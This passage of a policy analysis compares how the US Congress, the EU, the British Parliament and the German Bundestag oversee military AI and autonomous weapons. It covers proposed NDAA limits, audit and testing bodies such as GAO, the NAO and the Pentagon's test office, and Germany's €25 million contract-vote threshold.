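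The draft would put the directive's review process into law and add criteria for the tests. The Pentagon would review a system's design for human oversight and for danger to anyone who is not a target, then review it again before use and update the legal assessment. Its independent test office, whose budget the administration wants to cut sharply, would have to check that the system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. For the €40 million drones in the earlier example, this would mean testing them against new kinds of jamming and camouflage as well as on a clear test range.

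The incident repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are particularly useful because they can reveal a fault without anyone being killed, as when a drone locks onto an ambulance but loses power before it strikes. Just Security criticises the bills more generally for concentrating on technical failures. Few specifically require the Pentagon to record harm to civilians, or cases in which staff trusted the software too much.

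The draft's clearest clause forbids the use of these technologies in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed a similar ban in 2023. The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, so a model could still help draw up the list of targets a president would choose from.

The draft forbids certain domestic surveillance activities, but the Arms Control Association found its protections less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. This was the draft's weakest area, although domestic surveillance was one of the two uses Anthropic had refused and the dispute had just made the issue urgent.

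The draft also prohibits autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, and Just Security notes that it drops Slotkin's waiver. But the ban could still allow weapons that select their own targets, because a commander's decision to launch might count as the necessary judgment, as it might under the directive. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies and would create a military command for robotics and autonomous systems. Congress could therefore pass a law that is more permissive on fully autonomous weapons than Anthropic's contract was.

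### The House version and the state of the bill

The House of Representatives chose a looser method. Its bill orders the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09, within a year. The new policy would have to cover human responsibility and intervention, training, testing, risk reduction, and records that auditors can follow. It would also have to identify who authorises, supervises and ends the use of force. The Pentagon would still write the rules and could rewrite them later, as long as it covered the required subjects.

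The House bill's policy would cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force. This should include software that proposes a flight route for a strike or adds a building to a target list, even if the software never controls a weapon. The Senate draft has much firmer requirements and also covers AI used in targeting, but it is less certain to cover mission planning. A planning model that selects the hour of an attack can greatly affect how many civilians are in the street, even if it doesn't choose the target.

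The House bill would also set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and require doctrine for uncrewed autonomous systems that complies with safety and legal requirements. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft did not strengthen human control.

The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate has moved more slowly. BillTrack50, a website that follows legislation, lists the latest action on the committee's bill as the withdrawal, on 23 July, of a motion to begin debate. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' bills in mid-October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*,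 the Senate's was still the committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include firm limits in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

As of early December, negotiators do not appear to have published a compromise. They could keep the Senate's detailed rules, settle for the House's order to update the directive, or drop both. The final vote on an NDAA often comes in December, and any bill this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 lapses. None of the limits in either version binds the Pentagon until a final act passes.

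### An exclusion in the European Defence Fund

The European Union already has a legal limit of this kind on its defence funding. The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research and development and has a budget of about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its founding regulation, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in 2021, bars grants for developing lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of "meaningful human control" over choosing and attacking targets in strikes against people. The fund may still support early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

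The European Parliament had pressed for this exclusion, which applies before a project is funded. Companies have to describe the project in a proposal, which the European Commission screens for ethical and legal problems. A company that wants a grant for a drone therefore has a reason to design human control into it from the start. In the United States, officials might not check a system against the Senate's proposed rules until it is under development.

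The exclusion covers only the fund's own grants, so a member state can still pay for an excluded weapon from its national budget, and a private investor can also fund one. The regulation also allows funding for a missile defence system that fires at incoming rockets without human approval, because the target is not a person. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies to a drone that attacks vehicles, since vehicles usually have people in them. "Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition, and the Commission would have to decide whether one operator watching 20 drones still has it. The fund's rules expire at the end of 2027, so legislators will have to renew the exclusion to keep it.

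### Vague words, waivers and secret readings

The difficulty with definitions is much greater in wartime. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, about one every 86 seconds. Several teams would have worked at once, so each target may have received more time than that. But if an officer has to approve hundreds of recommendations in a shift, a rule requiring "appropriate" judgment does not specify how long each one needs or what the officer must examine. None of the Senate bills sets a minimum. They also deal mainly with the final decision to attack, although an analyst's software may have made the important mistake days earlier.

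Supporters of legislation can reply that courts and officials apply words such as "reasonable" everyday. The Senate draft is also more specific than the directive in ways that an inspector could check, such as whether a weapon has a working stop function and whether its records exist. If the Pentagon reads "appropriate" too generously, Congress can tighten the definition in the next NDAA, though that would take a willing majority and probably a president willing to sign.

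Waivers raise a similar disagreement. An exception for urgent military need is most likely to apply in a war, when the pressure to use an untested weapon is greatest. The Senate draft does not mention the waiver in Directive 3000.09, and Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether that waiver would survive. If it did, the deputy secretary might be able to skip a review that Congress thought it had made compulsory. Defenders of waivers argue that commanders will not obey a law without them. A rule with no exceptions could stop the army from using a drone that would save a surrounded unit, and the government might then break the rule or persuade Congress to repeal it. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write the directive into law, keep some power to waive it, and have the rules expire after a year or two so that members must reconsider them.

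A government can also weaken a statute by interpreting it in private. The United States did this with the Patriot Act, which let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. From 2006 a secret court accepted the government's view that the telephone records of nearly everyone in the country could be relevant. The public learned of the resulting surveillance programme only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents about it. Two years later a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised the programme.

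The same could happen to a ban on using AI for domestic surveillance. Government lawyers might conclude that using a model to search location data bought from an advertising company is not "monitoring", because the company collected the data. Members who heard of this in a classified briefing could not explain it to voters. Congress could reduce the risk by naming such cases in the statute, so the loose wording of the Senate's surveillance clause matters. It could also require the Pentagon to give its legal interpretations to the defence committees and publish an unclassified version.

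Finally, somebody has to enforce the rule. American courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete injury themselves, and they are reluctant to judge military operations. Members of Congress can rarely sue over a law the government ignores. In 2017 the appeals court in Washington refused to consider a claim by the relatives of two Yemenis killed in an American drone strike, because it considered the strike a political question for the other branches. Somebody who lost a relative to an autonomous weapon would probably face the same obstacle, and might never find out which software had chosen the target. Anthropic could sue because it had lost business, but its case was about its own treatment.

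Defenders of statutory limits expect them to work mainly through the people who buy, review and supply weapons, rather than through lawsuits. A programme manager who knows that the law requires a stop function will put it in the tender, and a military lawyer can refuse to clear a weapon without one. An officer can point to the statute when a superior wants to skip a test. A contract for "any lawful use" does not require a supplier to help with an unlawful one, so the company could refuse without imposing its own views on the Pentagon. But it would have to know what its model was doing inside a classified system, and the Pentagon may not tell it.

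## The case for reports, testing and audits

A vote on a contract and a limit in law both depend on somebody knowing what the software does. A budget committee that handles six submissions in one sitting cannot find out whether a drone will mistake a bus for a lorry, and a second sitting would hardly help, because the answer is in test data that few members could interpret. Supporters of a third approach conclude that legislators should make the ministry disclose what it buys and how well it works, should pay for independent testing, and should step in when something goes wrong, rather than try to judge systems one at a time.

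Reports, testing and audits can cover purchases that a contract vote misses. An auditor can examine an order too small to reach the German budget committee, and review it again after the supplier has changed the software. The army can still buy quickly. But the state may have already paid for a purchase, such as the €40 million drones, by the time members act on a report about it.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

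McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish two kinds of oversight. Johnson (2003) quotes their definitions in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, a paper on how Congress supervises the intelligence agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, to find violations and discourage others. In a "fire alarm", Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of breaking the rules and seek a remedy. Because members of Congress seldom looked for problems themselves, many political scientists in the early 1980s thought that Congress neglected its duty to supervise government agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that these critics had overlooked fire alarms.

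For the drones, committee staff might patrol by visiting the test range every few months and asking for five trial reports of their own choosing. An alarm might come from an operator who writes to a member of parliament after the software locks onto an ambulance, or from a rival manufacturer that says the army ignored poor test results.

Patrols are expensive, and much of what they examine is in order. Magazinnik explains in *Class 11*, a lecture for an MIT course on American politics, that members who want to be re-elected have good reason to prefer alarms. Interest groups pay for the monitoring, and members can concentrate on problems that voters care about and take credit for fixing them. McCubbins and Schwartz inferred that agencies were far more accountable to Congress than they appeared.

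Johnson cites the political scientist Joel Aberbach, who found that by the time of his 1990 book Congress was checking domestic agencies on its own initiative more than it was responding to complaints. Aberbach thought that voters had come to distrust government after Vietnam and Watergate, so members gained by being seen to look for faults. But he also found that "most oversight takes place in a general advocacy context", with members speaking up for programmes they already liked. Magazinnik's lecture adds an objection from Rachel Potter, who studies how agencies make rules, that officials can choose procedures that suit them before an inspection begins. A defence ministry has this advantage when it writes the test plan for its own drone.

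### What secrecy does to patrols and alarms

Oversight that relies on people raising the alarm works only if somebody notices the problem, has evidence of it and can safely tell someone with the power to act. When the software is secret, there may be no such person. The officer who approved a strike may have seen only a score on a screen. An engineer who has read the test results could face prosecution for showing them to a journalist. American law protects members of the armed forces who report wrongdoing to Congress, but a complaint about a classified system still has to reach a member of Congress or an aide with clearance to hear it.

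Suppliers could also raise the alarm. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks lists technology companies and foreign allies among the outsiders who might check secret programmes, because they have their own knowledge of the tools and the government needs their help. Anthropic reportedly asked about the use of Claude in the Maduro operation, a small example of a supplier raising concerns, but the company's later treatment may discourage others from asking.

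The history of the CIA suggests that alarms can work in secret fields, though slowly and largely by luck. For nearly three decades after 1947, Congress mostly left the agency alone. In 1973 the CIA's director tried to brief John Stennis, a senior overseer in the Senate, on operations abroad, and Stennis answered, "No, no, my boy, don't tell me." Late in 1974, the *New York Times* published allegations that the CIA had spied on people inside the United States. Investigators later found assassination plots, illegal wiretaps and files on more than a million Americans. By 1977 both houses had permanent intelligence committees.

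Those committees were meant to be the patrol. In the mid-1980s, White House staff secretly supported rebels in Nicaragua in defiance of Congress, and when committee leaders asked about the rumours, the staff denied them in person. A Middle Eastern newspaper broke the story in 1986. In Johnson's account, then, the press exposed both scandals, the second after officials had misled a patrol that was already in place. Overseers are in a weak position when they depend on the agency's own answers.

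The political scientist Amy Zegart puts much of the blame on Congress, which she says has limited expertise in intelligence and weak power over the intelligence budget. In her account, the system suits members seeking re-election and committees protecting their jurisdiction. Opinio Juris' *Eyes on Spies* (2011), a review of her book, finds her evidence on how Congress behaves strong enough to support the predictions of the theory of incentives. The same incentives apply to military AI. A member who spends years learning how targeting software fails will have little to show voters, because most of that knowledge will be classified.

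AI also makes the inspector's work harder. Deeks describes a "double black box", in which officials keep the programme secret and even the programmers cannot fully explain why a model produced a particular answer. Useful inspections would need people with both security clearance and technical skill. They would have to see the version of the software that units actually use, its test data and records of past errors, and preferably run their own tests. They would also have to inspect the software again after each important update.

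Deeks suggests that Congress could create a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff, or pass a law on high-risk uses modelled on the rules for covert action. She argues that Congress should at least require regular reports, as it already does for offensive cyber operations. A permanent staff would probably help most, because a committee can do little with a report on a model's error rate if it has no staff to ask how the Pentagon measured it.

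### Two British inquiries

Britain depends heavily on this kind of oversight. The House of Commons approves the defence ministry's spending only in very large blocks, so members influence purchases mainly by asking questions and publishing what they learn.

The House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). In its report that December, the committee found that the Ministry of Defence's promise to be "responsible" in its use of AI had not "lived up to reality". The ministry had also said that it welcomed transparency and challenge, but the committee had not yet found this to be true. Drone Wars UK campaigns against armed drones, but its *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) describes the committee's members as coming entirely from the core of the political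 and security establishment, which makes their criticism harder to dismiss.

According to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, the committee wanted Parliament to have a larger role in decisions on autonomous weapons. Most of its specific requests were for information. It asked the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, publish its annual spending on military AI, and give Parliament enough time and material to examine the policy. It also asked for proof that the ministry's legal reviews could handle weapons that keep learning after the army fields them.

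In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), the UK Government rejected the definition. It feared that campaigners would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning such weapons, and that the ban would cover systems that could act autonomously but that the armed forces prevented from doing so. That worry is understandable for a government that opposes a ban, but if a member of Parliament asks how many autonomous weapons Britain owns, nobody can check the answer, because the ministry has not decided what to count.

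The ministry said it wanted to be transparent about spending but found reliable figures "extremely challenging" to produce, and compared the task to pricing the AI in a smartphone. The comparison is fair for a drone whose guidance software comes as part of the aircraft. It is less convincing for a licence to use a general-purpose model or a contract for targeting software, because the AI is most of what the ministry buys. The ministry could have published those amounts and listed the other systems without a price. Instead, it promised to look for "medium-term solutions", and does not appear to have published a regular figure since.

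The government accepted more when the committee's request matched its own policy. It agreed that people must remain accountable for the use of weapons and that operators need proper training, though they need not know as much as a software engineer. It promised to share "suitable information" about classified programmes with Parliament through "appropriate mechanisms", but it would decide what was suitable. It also promised that in early 2024 it would issue detailed internal rules on applying its ethical principles. The ministry published them that November as Joint Service Publication 936. Like Directive 3000.09 in the United States, they are only departmental policy.

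The House of Commons Defence Committee, by contrast, wanted the ministry to make more use of AI. Its inquiry began in December 2023, and the general election of July 2024 interrupted it. *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), the committee's report, criticised a "say-do gap" in which the ministry described AI as transformative but treated it as a novelty. The committee wanted an action plan with ways to measure progress, a fund to turn successful prototypes into equipment, easier access for small companies, and a ministry more comfortable with taking risks.

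This kind of oversight fits Aberbach's description of advocacy. The committee pressed the ministry hard, and some of its demands, such as a progress report on military data by July 2025, would help anyone trying to hold the ministry to account. But it did not invite evidence on safety and accountability, which it left to the earlier Lords inquiry. Emma Lewell-Buck, a Labour member, said this when she presented the report to the Commons, according to Parallel Parliament's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025).

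That division of labour would have worked if the Lords had kept asking questions. But they set up their committee for a single inquiry, and the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee page lists no current one. The government published its reply to the Commons committee in April 2025, and the parliamentary record for the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025) gives 3 September 2025 as the end of the inquiry. Neither inquiry left a body in place to check each year whether the ministry had kept its safety promises.

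Ministers have moved faster on adopting military AI than on setting rules for it. In July 2025, a month after promising the digital targeting web, the government launched UK Defence Innovation, an agency with at least £400 million to spend in its first year. This partly meets the Commons committee's call for a fund. In October 2026 a Conservative member asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The minister cited a United Nations resolution, an international series of meetings on responsible military AI, and work with NATO, but did not mention any binding limit (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). The same month, Overton (2026) warned in *Britain's military AI revolution*, an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, that secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards were putting human control in doubt.

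### What British auditors can reach

Britain has a permanent body that monitors government spending, the National Audit Office (NAO). Its head is an officer of the House of Commons, chooses what to investigate and has a legal right to see departments' papers. The NAO can examine whether the defence ministry spent money economically and got what it wanted, but it may not question the aim of a policy. Auditors could therefore report that targeting software missed its deadline and failed its trials, but not that Britain should do without such software.

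The NAO's findings go to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which an opposition member chairs. The committee questions the ministry's most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for the ministry's spending. The government must then say in writing which recommendations it accepts, and the committee can call officials back.

Civil servants can also raise the alarm. If a minister insists on a purchase that the senior official considers poor value or unworkable, the official must ask for a written order before going ahead. The order goes to the NAO, which passes it to the committee. An official who doubted that the €40 million drones would work could use this procedure without leaking anything, although few officials want a public dispute with their minister.

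Auditors found out a great deal about the Ajax armoured vehicle, but late. The ministry had ordered 589 vehicles for £5.5 billion. In March 2022 the NAO reported that the ministry had paid £3.2 billion and received 26, none of them in service. Soldiers had suffered from noise and vibration in trials, and an internal review had already found that warnings circulated in the ministry for years before senior officials acted. The Public Accounts Committee condemned the programme that June. In November 2025, weeks after the ministry declared the first vehicles ready for use, about 30 soldiers fell ill on an exercise. A software fault, such as ranking the wrong building slightly too high, would be much easier to miss than a fault that makes a vehicle's crew sick.

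British auditors have done little public work on military AI. For its main report on AI in government, published in March 2024, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies about their plans and controls but did not test any weapon or targeting system. A year later, the Public Accounts Committee complained that departments had published only 33 records on a register meant to show how they use algorithms. Departments can keep a system off that register for national security reasons, so it would be a poor guide to military AI even if every department used it properly.

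### What the Pentagon must report

Congress can write its demands for information into law, which a British select committee cannot do. Section 1061 of the 2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of waivers for autonomous weapons. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that the section also gives Congress some view of the department's legal analysis. The previous year's act already required an annual report until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and fields.

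With these reports, committee staff can ask about a particular weapon while there may still be time to change how units use it. But the committees get a notice only if the Pentagon first decides that a system needs a review. If its lawyers conclude that a piece of targeting software is only an aid to an officer, the directive does not require a review, so there is no waiver and no notice. A year without notices could mean that the department followed every rule or that it read the rules narrowly. To find out which, the committees would have to ask for a list of systems that officials considered and left out, and the reporting duties described so far do not clearly entitle them to one.

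Section 1533 of the act requires a standard method for assessing AI models, which covers more than weapons. The method must include testing procedures, security requirements and "compliance with ethical principles". Kraus doubts that the Pentagon will apply it as cautiously as the text suggests. Hegseth's strategy memo of January 2026 also calls for weighing risks "as if we were at war" and sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" to tackle whatever slows AI down. The board could easily see a demanding test as a barrier.

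Other parts of the same act suggest that Congress wants both faster purchases and more information about them, and the same officials will have to provide both. Section 218 sets up a second, quicker route for testing new software programmes. *The FY26 NDAA*, a summary by the House Armed Services Committee's Republican majority, praises lighter rules for smaller programmes and a duty to look for commercial products first. It also lists money for the inspector general's audits and quarterly reports on certain defence funds. Each intelligence agency must also track how effective, safe and lawful its AI systems are.

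### The Government Accountability Office

Most members of Congress could not assess these reports without help. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does some of this work for them. In Aberbach's survey, as Johnson describes it, evaluations by such support agencies were the second most common form of oversight, after staff talking to officials.

GAO's work on military AI has mainly exposed gaps in what the Pentagon knows about itself. In 2022 it reported that the Pentagon had counted at least 685 AI projects, but that this unclassified count was incomplete and officials had no full plan for finishing it. In June 2023 it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, and that the army, navy and air force had none of their own. That December it reported that the Pentagon had not defined its AI workforce, so nobody could say how many AI workers it had or needed.

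These administrative findings matter for every other form of control. Congress cannot check that the Pentagon has assessed all its major AI systems without a reliable list of them. GAO also keeps a public record of whether departments act on its recommendations, so members can ask about specific ones a year later. The Pentagon can still agree with a recommendation and not carry it out. Its department-wide financial audits are a warning, because it failed each of the first eight, from 2018 to 2025, and Congress kept increasing its budget.

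GAO mostly examines how the Pentagon manages its programmes. It does not run the field trials that would show how a drone behaves when an enemy is jamming it, so Congress relies on testers inside the Pentagon for those.

### The shrinking test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it suspected that the armed services judged their own weapons too leniently. The services run most of the trials, but the office approves test plans for major programmes, watches the trials and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. The Pentagon cannot move a major weapon into full production until Congress has the director's report, although it can go ahead even if the report is bad. In December 2024 the office issued a manual on testing weapons that use AI.

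Five months later, in May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, or about 0.03 per cent of the $901 billion that the 2026 NDAA authorised for defence. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed the delivery of weapons. Congress set up a separate office because the services' own testers answer to the organisations that want the weapon.

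The administration has requested a further cut to the office's budget for 2027, and the Senate draft would add new tests for autonomous weapons. If Congress passed both, a much smaller staff would take on harder work, because a drone's software may change every few weeks while a tank stays much the same between trials. The office could concentrate on the riskiest systems, but it would then have to trust the services on the rest.

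The cuts expose a weakness in this approach, which is that Congress can require a report by law, but the executive employs most of the people who gather the facts for it. A minister who dislikes scrutiny can cut those staff without changing the reporting requirement. Congress could respond by setting a minimum number of testers in law, or by giving the work and its funding to an outside body such as GAO.

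### Germany's armaments reports

In Germany, members of parliament themselves gave up a source of information. From 2015 the defence ministry produced an armaments report, usually twice a year, that compared major projects with their original schedules and budgets. In June 2025 the governing parties used their majority on the budget committee to stop it, although all the opposition parties voted against. According to Wolfenstein (2025), in *Increasing confidentiality in the Bundestag*, the decision also ended reports on speeding up procurement and on the equipment that the armed forces had handed to Ukraine.

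The coalition said it was cutting bureaucracy. Some reports do take up officials' time and go unread. The committee had planned to discuss at its next meeting which ones it still needed but, according to Wolfenstein, the coalition brought its motion forward without warning. Sebastian Schäfer, the Greens' budget spokesman, pointed out that a constitutional change had just removed the limit on borrowing for defence. Under the plans at the time, the yearly defence budget would grow from about €62 billion in 2025 to almost €153 billion in 2029.

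Wolfenstein's account relies largely on statements by opposition members, who had an interest in making the decision sound dramatic. Without published minutes, it is hard to check the motion's exact wording, or whether the committee suspended the reports or abolished them.

Members kept their vote on contracts above €25 million, and individual members can still put questions to the ministry, but they no longer get a regular account of projects they have already approved. When the ministry asks for a second batch of drones, it is most useful to know whether the first batch came late, what it cost in the end and whether units can use it. The rapporteurs can ask for this each time, but they have to think to ask. The decision also shows how easily a majority can end a report that rests only on a committee's request. The American reports on waivers are harder to stop because Congress would have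 to change the law.

### Comparing countries

Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption, publishes the Government Defence Integrity Index, which compares how well countries guard against corruption in defence. The 2020 edition covered 86 countries. For each country, a researcher answered 77 questions, many with several parts, and scored each part from 0 to 100 in steps of 25 against a written description. Other experts reviewed the answers, and governments could comment. Each country's average score determines its grade, from A to F.

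Two of the questions deal directly with parliamentary scrutiny. One asks whether the legislature has a formal right to examine defence policy, whether it uses that right to influence decisions, and whether the government or the military can interfere. The other looks at the defence committee: how much its members know, how often it examines policy, whether it conducts longer inquiries, and whether the ministry acts on its recommendations. Legal powers are scored separately from their use, so a parliament with every legal right but a passive committee would score well on formal rights and badly on other parts.

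Britain and Germany both received a B overall in 2020, and the United States received a C. This is some evidence that a contract vote is not essential, since Britain has no such vote and received the same grade as Germany. The evidence is weak, though, because the overall grade also covers areas such as soldiers' pay, bribery and conduct on operations, so a country can make up for poor scrutiny of procurement with strong rules in those areas.

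The 2020 grades also came before Germany put its contract rule into law and halted its armaments reports, and before the Pentagon's test office lost staff. None of the index's questions cover whether a committee could understand a test of targeting software. The index assesses corruption, but a ministry can buy an unreliable model through an honest tender. New Zealand was the only country with an A. Its armed forces are small and buy little, so its grade is weak evidence of how well its parliament would oversee the purchase of software that chooses a thousand targets a day.

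## The case for lighter control, and what scrutiny costs in time

Contract votes, legal limits and independent tests all take time, and supporters of lighter control think armed forces no longer have that time. They would let ministers and officers choose equipment quickly and answer for the results later. Their argument is strongest for drones and software, because a drone may be out of date before it is delivered, while a tank can serve for 40 years. In 2024 Russia began flying attack drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so need no radio link, and within about a year both sides in Ukraine were using them widely. An army that spent that year getting approval for new jammers would have received them just as more and more enemy drones became immune to jamming.

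### Why supporters want speed

Germany's conservatives set out this view at length in the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Reformplan für das Beschaffungswesen der Bundeswehr bis 2029* (2025), which their members of the Bundestag adopted a month before the party won the 2025 election. They thought Russia could be ready to challenge NATO in a conventional war within five to eight years. They argued that weapons often stay in service for more than 40 years, while almost all future improvements will come from software, which companies replace faster and faster. In their view, Germany was equipping its army for the conflicts of the past. The new government made a similar case that October in its bill to speed up procurement, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur beschleunigten Planung und Beschaffung für die Bundeswehr* (2025), which begins with the threat from Russia.

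In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, Pete Hegseth warned against moving too slowly and told the Pentagon to make suppliers' newest models available to its staff within 30 days of their public release. Congress could hardly hold a hearing on each model in that time, let alone commission a test.

Slow buying can also get troops killed. In February 2005, US Marine commanders in Iraq urgently asked for 1,169 vehicles with hulls that deflect the blast of roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make such vehicles its top buying priority until May 2007, and in the meantime bombs killed many troops in weaker vehicles. Congress did not cause this delay, however. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the request had stalled inside the Marine Corps.

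Incentives may make the problem worse. Officials and legislators usually get the blame for a drone that fails, but rarely for one that arrives two years late. Each person who can stop a purchase therefore has a reason to ask for another report, and a process with many such people will tend to be too cautious.

The German government also makes a constitutional argument. In its *Beschaffungen im Verteidigungsbereich* (2026), it declined to answer opposition members who had asked when ministers and senior officers first learned of NATO's new equipment requirements. It cited the Federal Constitutional Court, which has held that parliament exercises political control and should not supervise every administrative step. That principle mainly protects ministers' internal deliberations, so it is a weaker objection to a vote on a finished contract.

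### What Germany and the United States have loosened

In 2022, Germany passed a temporary law to speed up military purchases. It dealt with armaments and was due to expire at the end of 2026. On 15 January 2026, the Bundestag replaced it with a much broader law, which runs until 2035 and covers everything the armed forces need, including civilian goods, for contracts above the EU's tender thresholds.

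Under the new law, officials do not have to divide large orders into smaller lots, a practice that helps small companies compete. They can more easily use the treaty clause that lets EU states set aside normal tender rules to protect essential security interests, and can exclude companies from outside the EU. Courts and review bodies should handle complaints from losing bidders faster. Start-ups can get advance payments more easily, which matters because many drone and software companies are young.

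Members also added a provision on updates and upgrades, according to the budget committee's report on the bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur beschleunigten Planung und Beschaffung für die Bundeswehr* (Bareiß, Wiehle and colleagues, 2026). If a drone contract already includes later versions of the software, the ministry may not need a new contract for them. That would save time, but members might not get a new vote when an update changes how the drone behaves.

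The government separately raised the limits below which officials can use simpler procedures, effective 1 August 2025. Under the *Abweichende Verwaltungsvorschriften für die Vergabe öffentlicher Aufträge* (2025), for example, they can give a builder an order worth up to €1 million without a tender. Bareiß and colleagues estimated that the higher limits would save the federal administration about €22.7 million a year and companies about €6.9 million. They expected the law itself to save the administration at least €178,000. These figures measure paperwork rather than the time a purchase takes, but they suggest that much of the routine burden came from small orders, which the Bundestag never votes on.

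The German defence industry wanted the bill to go further. In his evidence, Hans Christoph Atzpodien, who heads the industry's association, welcomed the easier advance payments but asked for wider use of a procedure in which the buyer works out a solution with several bidders before they make final offers.

The American reforms are in the NDAA for 2026. They grew out of two bills, the SPEED Act from the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee and the FoRGED Act from Roger Wicker, who chairs its Senate counterpart. The final act puts one senior official in charge of a group of related programmes, so fewer people must agree before money or requirements change. Suppliers may now have to certify their cost figures only on contracts worth more than $10 million, a higher threshold than before. Below that threshold, a contracting officer has less evidence of whether a company with no competitors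 is charging too much.

Wicker's bill had proposed to repeal many older procurement laws, some of which required reports to Congress. But members also gained information, because the same act added the notices of waivers for autonomous weapons and the duties to assess AI models.

Some rules also save time, such as those that help soldiers repair their own equipment. Manufacturers often withhold the technical data needed for repairs, so units have to wait for a contractor. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the committee voted in June to strengthen the forces' "right to repair". Pat Harrigan, a Republican member and former soldier, said that approaching half of the equipment in some services was out of action. Mike Rogers, the committee's chairman and a sponsor of the SPEED Act, opposed the change because companies might have to choose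 between protecting their designs and working for the Pentagon. Drone units would also benefit from being able to alter their own software when the enemy changes its jamming.

### The threshold is still €25 million

Neither the acceleration law nor the new tender limits changed the threshold above which the German budget committee votes on a contract. Chomsky reports in *Bundestag budget committee approves €50 billion funding for 30 Bundeswehr modernisation projects* that attempts to raise the threshold have failed.

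Pressure to change the threshold has continued. *25-Millionen-Euro-Vorlagen inflationsbereinigen, allgemein Beschaffung vereinfachen und entbürokratisieren* (2025), an entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register by the Wirtschaftsrat der CDU, a business association, calls for it to rise with inflation. German consumer prices are about two and a half times as high as in 1981, when the committee set the original limit of DM 50 million. Full adjustment would put the threshold slightly above €60 million, so the committee would no longer vote on the €40 million drones in the earlier example.

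Table.Media's *25 million euro threshold* (2025) reports that Annette Lehnigk-Emden, the head of Germany's procurement office, reopened the debate over the threshold in August 2025. The governing parties had also proposed raising it in their coalition agreement. But the threshold is now in the Federal Budget Code, so members of parliament would have to pass a law reducing their own power.

Thomas Röwekamp, the Christian Democrat who chairs the defence committee, went further in September 2026, proposing to abolish the votes and set up a parliamentary body to supervise defence planning instead, according to Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026), a running record of German military purchases. His party's 2025 plan had also proposed moving parliament's involvement from the end of the process to the beginning, but it promised to leave the budget committee's rights intact.

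Members would gain an early say, as their Dutch colleagues have, but would no longer vote on the contract. With software, many of the most important details, such as who may change the model and who sees the test results, appear only in the contract. There is no sign yet of a bill to carry out Röwekamp's idea.

### More than a hundred submissions a year

The committee has dealt with many more contracts as Germany's defence budget has grown, which suggests that its vote is not a serious bottleneck. BMVg (2025), the German defence ministry, counted 55 submissions in 2023 and called that a record. There were 97 in 2024 and 103 in 2025, according to Großwald, which takes the 2025 figure from a review the ministry published in April 2026. Chomsky puts the value of these 255 submissions at €188.4 billion, more than the total for 2015 to 2022.

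The average value of a submission follows from the published totals.

| Period | Submissions | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, up to the main vote on the Arrow missile defence system | 40 | over €26 billion | about €650 million |
| 2025, whole year | 103 | over €83.5 billion | about €810 million |
| 17 December 2025, one sitting | 30 | €50 billion | about €1.7 billion |
| 2025 without that sitting | 73 | about €33.5 billion | about €460 million |
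| 2026, up to the summer recess | 44 | just under €19 billion | about €430 million |

The 2023 figures come from BMVg's *Haushaltsausschuss genehmigt Beschaffungs- und Entwicklungsprojekte in Höhe von über 4,4 Milliarden Euro*. In 2025 the average was more than 30 times the threshold, so most of the money would still come before the committee if the threshold rose to €60 million. Small drone and software contracts would be more likely to go without a vote than contracts for ships or armoured vehicles, which easily exceed either limit.

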